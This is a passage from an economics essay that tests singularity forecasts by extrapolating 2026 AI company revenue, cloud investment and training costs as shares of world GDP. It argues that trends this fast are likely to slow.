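The neutral reading for productivity is harder to reconcile with the views of the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson. In February 2026 he put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He argued that the economy was moving from a phase of investment and reorganisation to one in which those efforts begin to raise output. One good year doesn't stand out in the tracker, perhaps because its history includes the late 1990s, when productivity also grew quickly. The Decoder adds that the growth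 could come from spending on AI infrastructure rather than from using AI, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded a firm that helps companies adopt AI.

### Could the tests give early warning?

Nordhaus expects that an approaching singularity would "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare. This happens in his simulation because σ and the rate of improvement stay constant, so capital's share climbs for decades before growth takes off. In a real economy, there may be less warning. Past data on substitutability come from machines that couldn't do most jobs, and Nordhaus himself explains why substitutability could change suddenly. Flying a plane with one pilot instead of two doubles the output per pilot, but flying it with none makes output per pilot infinite.

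When the first version came out, Hanson also pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog, that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, but that this was far from the only possible model of a singularity. He asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model is a candidate, because growth in it can explode even with an elasticity well below 1. So a low elasticity doesn't rule out a singularity if the set of tasks that machines can do keeps expanding.

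Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar complaint in *Are we approaching the singularity?*. One accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity and, based on such economic arguments, put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at under 50 percent. But the commenter also noted that Nordhaus uses a fairly small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model, and saw no reason to trust this more than a projection fitted to thousands of years of world output. The commenter still considered today's slow growth informative, because periods of acceleration tend to cluster, and guessed that it might delay a singularity by 20 to 40 years.

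The benefits could also go largely unmeasured. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that the economist Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. If Spence is right, every test based on measured growth could stay neutral throughout the transformation.

The tracker is better at confirming a transformation than predicting one. At the launch, Brynjolfsson warned against relying on lagging indicators, but the lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, and it averages each measure over a year. Real interest rates are the main forward-looking measure, since they depend on what lenders and borrowers expect. They also respond to government borrowing and central banks, so a rise is hard to interpret.

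The faster the change, the less warning there might be. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 and doesn't present any of them as a forecast. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 percent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Capital's share would then be 55 percent, still far below Nordhaus's threshold of 80 percent, but it would have risen by almost 4 points a year, about eight times as fast as the linear trend he extrapolated. That trend doesn't reach 55 percent until 2046.

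## What dates do AI revenue and investment imply?

The formula behind Gada's 2060 date works just as well on AI companies' revenue as on his basket of computing products. AI services are a much smaller category, but they are growing so fast that the formula can put them at half of world GDP in the 2030s.

### The starting shares

ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, both quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

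OpenAI's figure is the less certain of the two. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. But *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors the same month that its run rate was about $50 billion.

Together the two companies have a run rate of $131 billion. In October the IMF forecast that world GDP in 2026 would be a little over $128 trillion at market exchange rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The starting share is therefore 0.10 percent, excluding what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI.

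Investment is larger than revenue. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720-740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The midpoint is 0.57 percent of world GDP.

### The dates

The IMF's April projections imply that nominal world GDP will grow by 4.6 percent a year from 2026 to 2031. If AI revenue doubles every year, its share of GDP grows by 2/1.046 − 1, or 91 percent a year. The table assumes that GDP keeps growing at the same rate after 2031 and, like the recalculated version of Gada's table, drops fractions of a year.

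| AI revenue | Yearly share growth | 1% of world GDP | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 187% | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Doubles every year | 91% | 2029 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Grows 30% a year | 24% | 2036 | 2047 | 2054 |

If AI revenue doubles every year, it reaches half of world GDP 25 years before Gada's basket does, although it starts from a share about 15 times smaller. The earlier date is due entirely to faster growth, since at Gada's rate of 7 percent a year, AI's share would not reach half until 2117.

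Even the growth rate in the fastest row is no higher than some recent rates. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times its level a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Ekonomim's *Anthropic'ten dev sıçrama* reports an estimate by the investment site Motley Fool that Anthropic's revenue may have grown by nearly 1,000 percent in a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue alone would reach half of world GDP in under three years. Extrapolating from OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November, however, would give no date.

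When growth is this fast, the starting share has little effect on the date. Halving it delays the date by eight months if revenue triples every year and by 13 months if revenue doubles every year. Using the $70 billion figure for OpenAI instead of $50 billion brings the date forward by less than three months if revenue doubles every year. Switching to the S-curve delays the date by only about a year.

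### How long the growth lasts

Suppose AI revenue doubles every year for a while, and AI's share of GDP then grows by Gada's 7 percent a year.

| Years of doubling | Run rate at the end | Share of world GDP at the end | Date for 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $131 billion | 0.1% | 2117 |
| 3 | $1.0 trillion | 0.7% | 2091 |
| 5 | $4.2 trillion | 2.6% | 2074 |
| 7 | $16.8 trillion | 9.5% | 2057 |
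| 9 | $67 trillion | 35% | 2040 |

Each extra year of doubling makes the implied date about eight and a half years earlier. AI revenue would have to double every year for almost seven more years to give Gada's date, and for more than nine to give a date in the 2030s.

Growth is more likely to fade gradually than to stop all at once. AI's share of world GDP has to double about 8.9 times to get from 0.10 to 50 percent. If revenue triples in the first year, the share doubles about one and a half times. If each later year adds 10 percent fewer doublings than the year before, the share reaches 50 percent in 2034. With 15 percent fewer, it gets there in 2039. With 20 percent fewer, it never does, because the doublings never total more than 7.6, and the share levels off just below 20 percent.

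The projected date is 2039 if growth slows by 15 percent a year, but there is no date at all if it slows by 20 percent. A few years of revenue data from two young companies are not enough to distinguish between these rates.

### Why growth slows with size

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has already slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47 percent in the third, when revenue reached almost $17 billion. The dollar increase fell much less, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Adding another $6.8 billion would have meant growth of only 59 percent, so most of the slowdown came from the larger base.

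If growth kept slowing as quickly as it did between those two quarters, Anthropic's revenue would level off at about $91 billion a year, or 0.07 percent of world GDP. This projection rests on two growth rates, too few for a reliable forecast, but the 2031 date also depends on extrapolating from a short stretch of data.

A larger company also needs more new revenue for each doubling. The two companies need another $131 billion to double their present revenue, which is small next to what the world spends on software or office wages. If AI revenue reached 10 percent of world GDP in the early 2030s, the next doubling would require about $17 trillion in new revenue, more than half of the present GDP of the United States. Customers would have to stop buying many other things, or AI would have to make the economy grow much faster.

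Competition can also slow revenue growth, because rivals cut prices to win customers. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's third-quarter recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. By the end of November, OpenAI's quarterly performance was still nearly 20 percent below its projections.

Dates like these can be wrong because growth slows, as it did at Google. According to its annual reports, Google's revenue grew by 92 percent between 2004 and 2005, from $3.2 billion to $6.1 billion. With those figures, and with world GDP at $47 trillion and growing by 6.5 percent a year, the formula would have predicted that Google would make up half of the world economy by about 2019. But Google's growth fell to 56 percent in 2007, 31 percent in 2008 and 9 percent in 2009. The recession explains some of the slowdown in 2008 and 2009, but growth had been falling every year before it. In 2019 the revenue of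 Google's parent company, Alphabet, was $162 billion, or 0.18 percent of world GDP.

AI companies may keep growing quickly for longer. Ekonomim reports that Alphabet took about 16 years to reach $65 billion in yearly revenue and Meta about 15, while Anthropic passed that level, at least as a run rate, in its sixth year. But this shows only that Anthropic reached that size sooner, not that its fast growth will last longer. Alphabet and Meta each had less than $1 billion in yearly revenue at five years old, with most of their growth still ahead.

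Very large technology companies still grow faster than the world economy, but far more slowly than these rates. The combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX rose 20.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Even in the middle of an AI boom, that growth was well below the 30 percent in the slowest row of the table of dates.

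### What forecasters and the companies expect

Forecasters who use AI revenue generally let its growth rate change over time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will surpass people, uses revenue as one of several reference points and assumes that its growth slows. This is more sensible than extrapolating at a constant growth rate, but the date then depends on how quickly growth slows, which is hard to estimate.

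Investors have had trouble forecasting Anthropic's revenue even a few months ahead. *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they had cut their forecasts for the end of 2026 to about $74 billion, which must be a run rate, since it is far more than the company could earn in the calendar year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a filing that its run rate had already reached $81 billion by the end of October, and warned that its growth might slow sharply.

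PYMNTS also gives a 2028 revenue target of $190-200 billion for Anthropic. If Anthropic's revenue for 2026 totals about $53 billion, it would have to almost double twice to meet the target. Its revenue would then be about 0.14 percent of world GDP.

Anthropic's contracts imply a similar size. EconoTimes reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, the contracted computing would correspond to revenue of about $180 billion a year. Revenue could be higher if Anthropic signs more contracts or earns more from each dollar of computing, but it has not yet ordered nearly enough computing to reach 1 percent of world GDP.

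### Investment by the cloud companies

The four companies in Fitzgerald's total spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If their investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10 percent of world GDP in 2031, pass about a quarter in 2032 and reach 50 percent in 2033. The 2033 figure makes no sense, because all the world's investment, including houses, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of GDP.

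Analysts already expect slower growth. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that the big cloud companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If the estimate covers the same four companies, their investment would grow by up to 59 percent from 2026, which moves the 50 percent date to 2036. If it covers more companies, growth would be even slower.

The companies are also running out of their own money to invest. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. Part of the money now comes from lenders. Five big technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Investment can keep growing faster than revenue only as long as lenders and shareholders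 are willing to fund it.

The choice of companies affects the date less. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. Adding SpaceX raises 2026 investment from 0.57 to 0.64 percent of world GDP, which makes the date about two months earlier at 84 percent growth.

Even a sound investment figure doesn't measure AI's output. A new data centre adds to GDP as investment while a company builds and equips it, but it provides services over the following years. If the cloud companies stopped expanding and only replaced old chips, their investment would fall, even though people might be using more AI than ever.

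Within a single country, investment also differs from local output because some investment goods are imported. The IMF expects the large import content of AI investment to offset its boost to US growth, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). The imported hardware instead adds to output in countries such as South Korea and Malaysia. The world as a whole has no imports, so dividing by world GDP is safer here than dividing by US GDP.

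### What the revenue figures mix up

A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue for the year. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if its run rate were $81 billion throughout the last quarter, its revenue for 2026 would be about $53 billion, a third less than that run rate.

The two companies also count sales differently. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales of this kind. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100, while OpenAI's can give $80. Adding the two companies' revenues therefore gives a total that doesn't consistently follow either method.

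Value added is much smaller than sales for both. At $1.70 of revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic spends about 59 percent of its revenue on computing. If it buys or rents all of that computing from other firms, its value added is at most 41 percent of its revenue. At the October run rate, that limit is $33 billion a year, or 0.026 percent of world GDP.

OpenAI's value added may even be negative. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. Value added is roughly wages plus operating profit plus depreciation, so OpenAI's was positive only if its wages and depreciation exceeded $10.9 billion. National statisticians might get a higher figure, because they count software and research a firm produces for its own use as output. Their figure would depend on how they treated the cost of developing new models.

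Adding revenue to investment would repeat the double counting found in IT spending, because Anthropic's customers have to cover the rent on its servers, and that rent has to cover the cost of the servers. Combining the two starting shares into an "AI share" of 0.67 percent would mix the cost of the machines with the price of what they produce.

Together, these corrections might remove three-quarters of the starting share. That would delay the 50 percent date by only two years if revenue kept doubling every year, but by more than six if it grew 30 percent a year. The corrections matter more for what the date means, because a company with negative value added has no positive share of GDP to extrapolate, however fast its sales grow.

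### Training costs as a share of GDP

Other researchers have used the same arithmetic to show that a trend can't continue. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. In a guest post for AI Impacts that year, Ryan Carey compared the cost of such runs with what companies and governments could afford. He concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically.

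Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology repeated the exercise in 2022. They calculated that, on the same trend, the largest model would cost more than US GDP by 2026. They didn't expect anyone to spend that much, so they thought growth in computing would have to slow down.

The trend did slow down. US GDP in 2026 is about $32.6 trillion, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together are investing about 2.2 percent of that amount in the year. Even if they had spent their whole investment on one training run, it would have cost only a forty-fifth of what the trend implied.

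Training costs kept rising, though at a slower rate. In a 2024 study with the research group Epoch AI, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost 1 percent of world GDP in about 2035, so even this slower trend probably can't last much more than a decade either.

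Carey's reasoning also applies to AI revenue. The 2031 date in the first table is better evidence that revenue will stop tripling before then than that AI will make up half of the world economy by then. The argument is weaker for Gada's 7 percent, because growth at that rate takes half a century to produce an absurd result.
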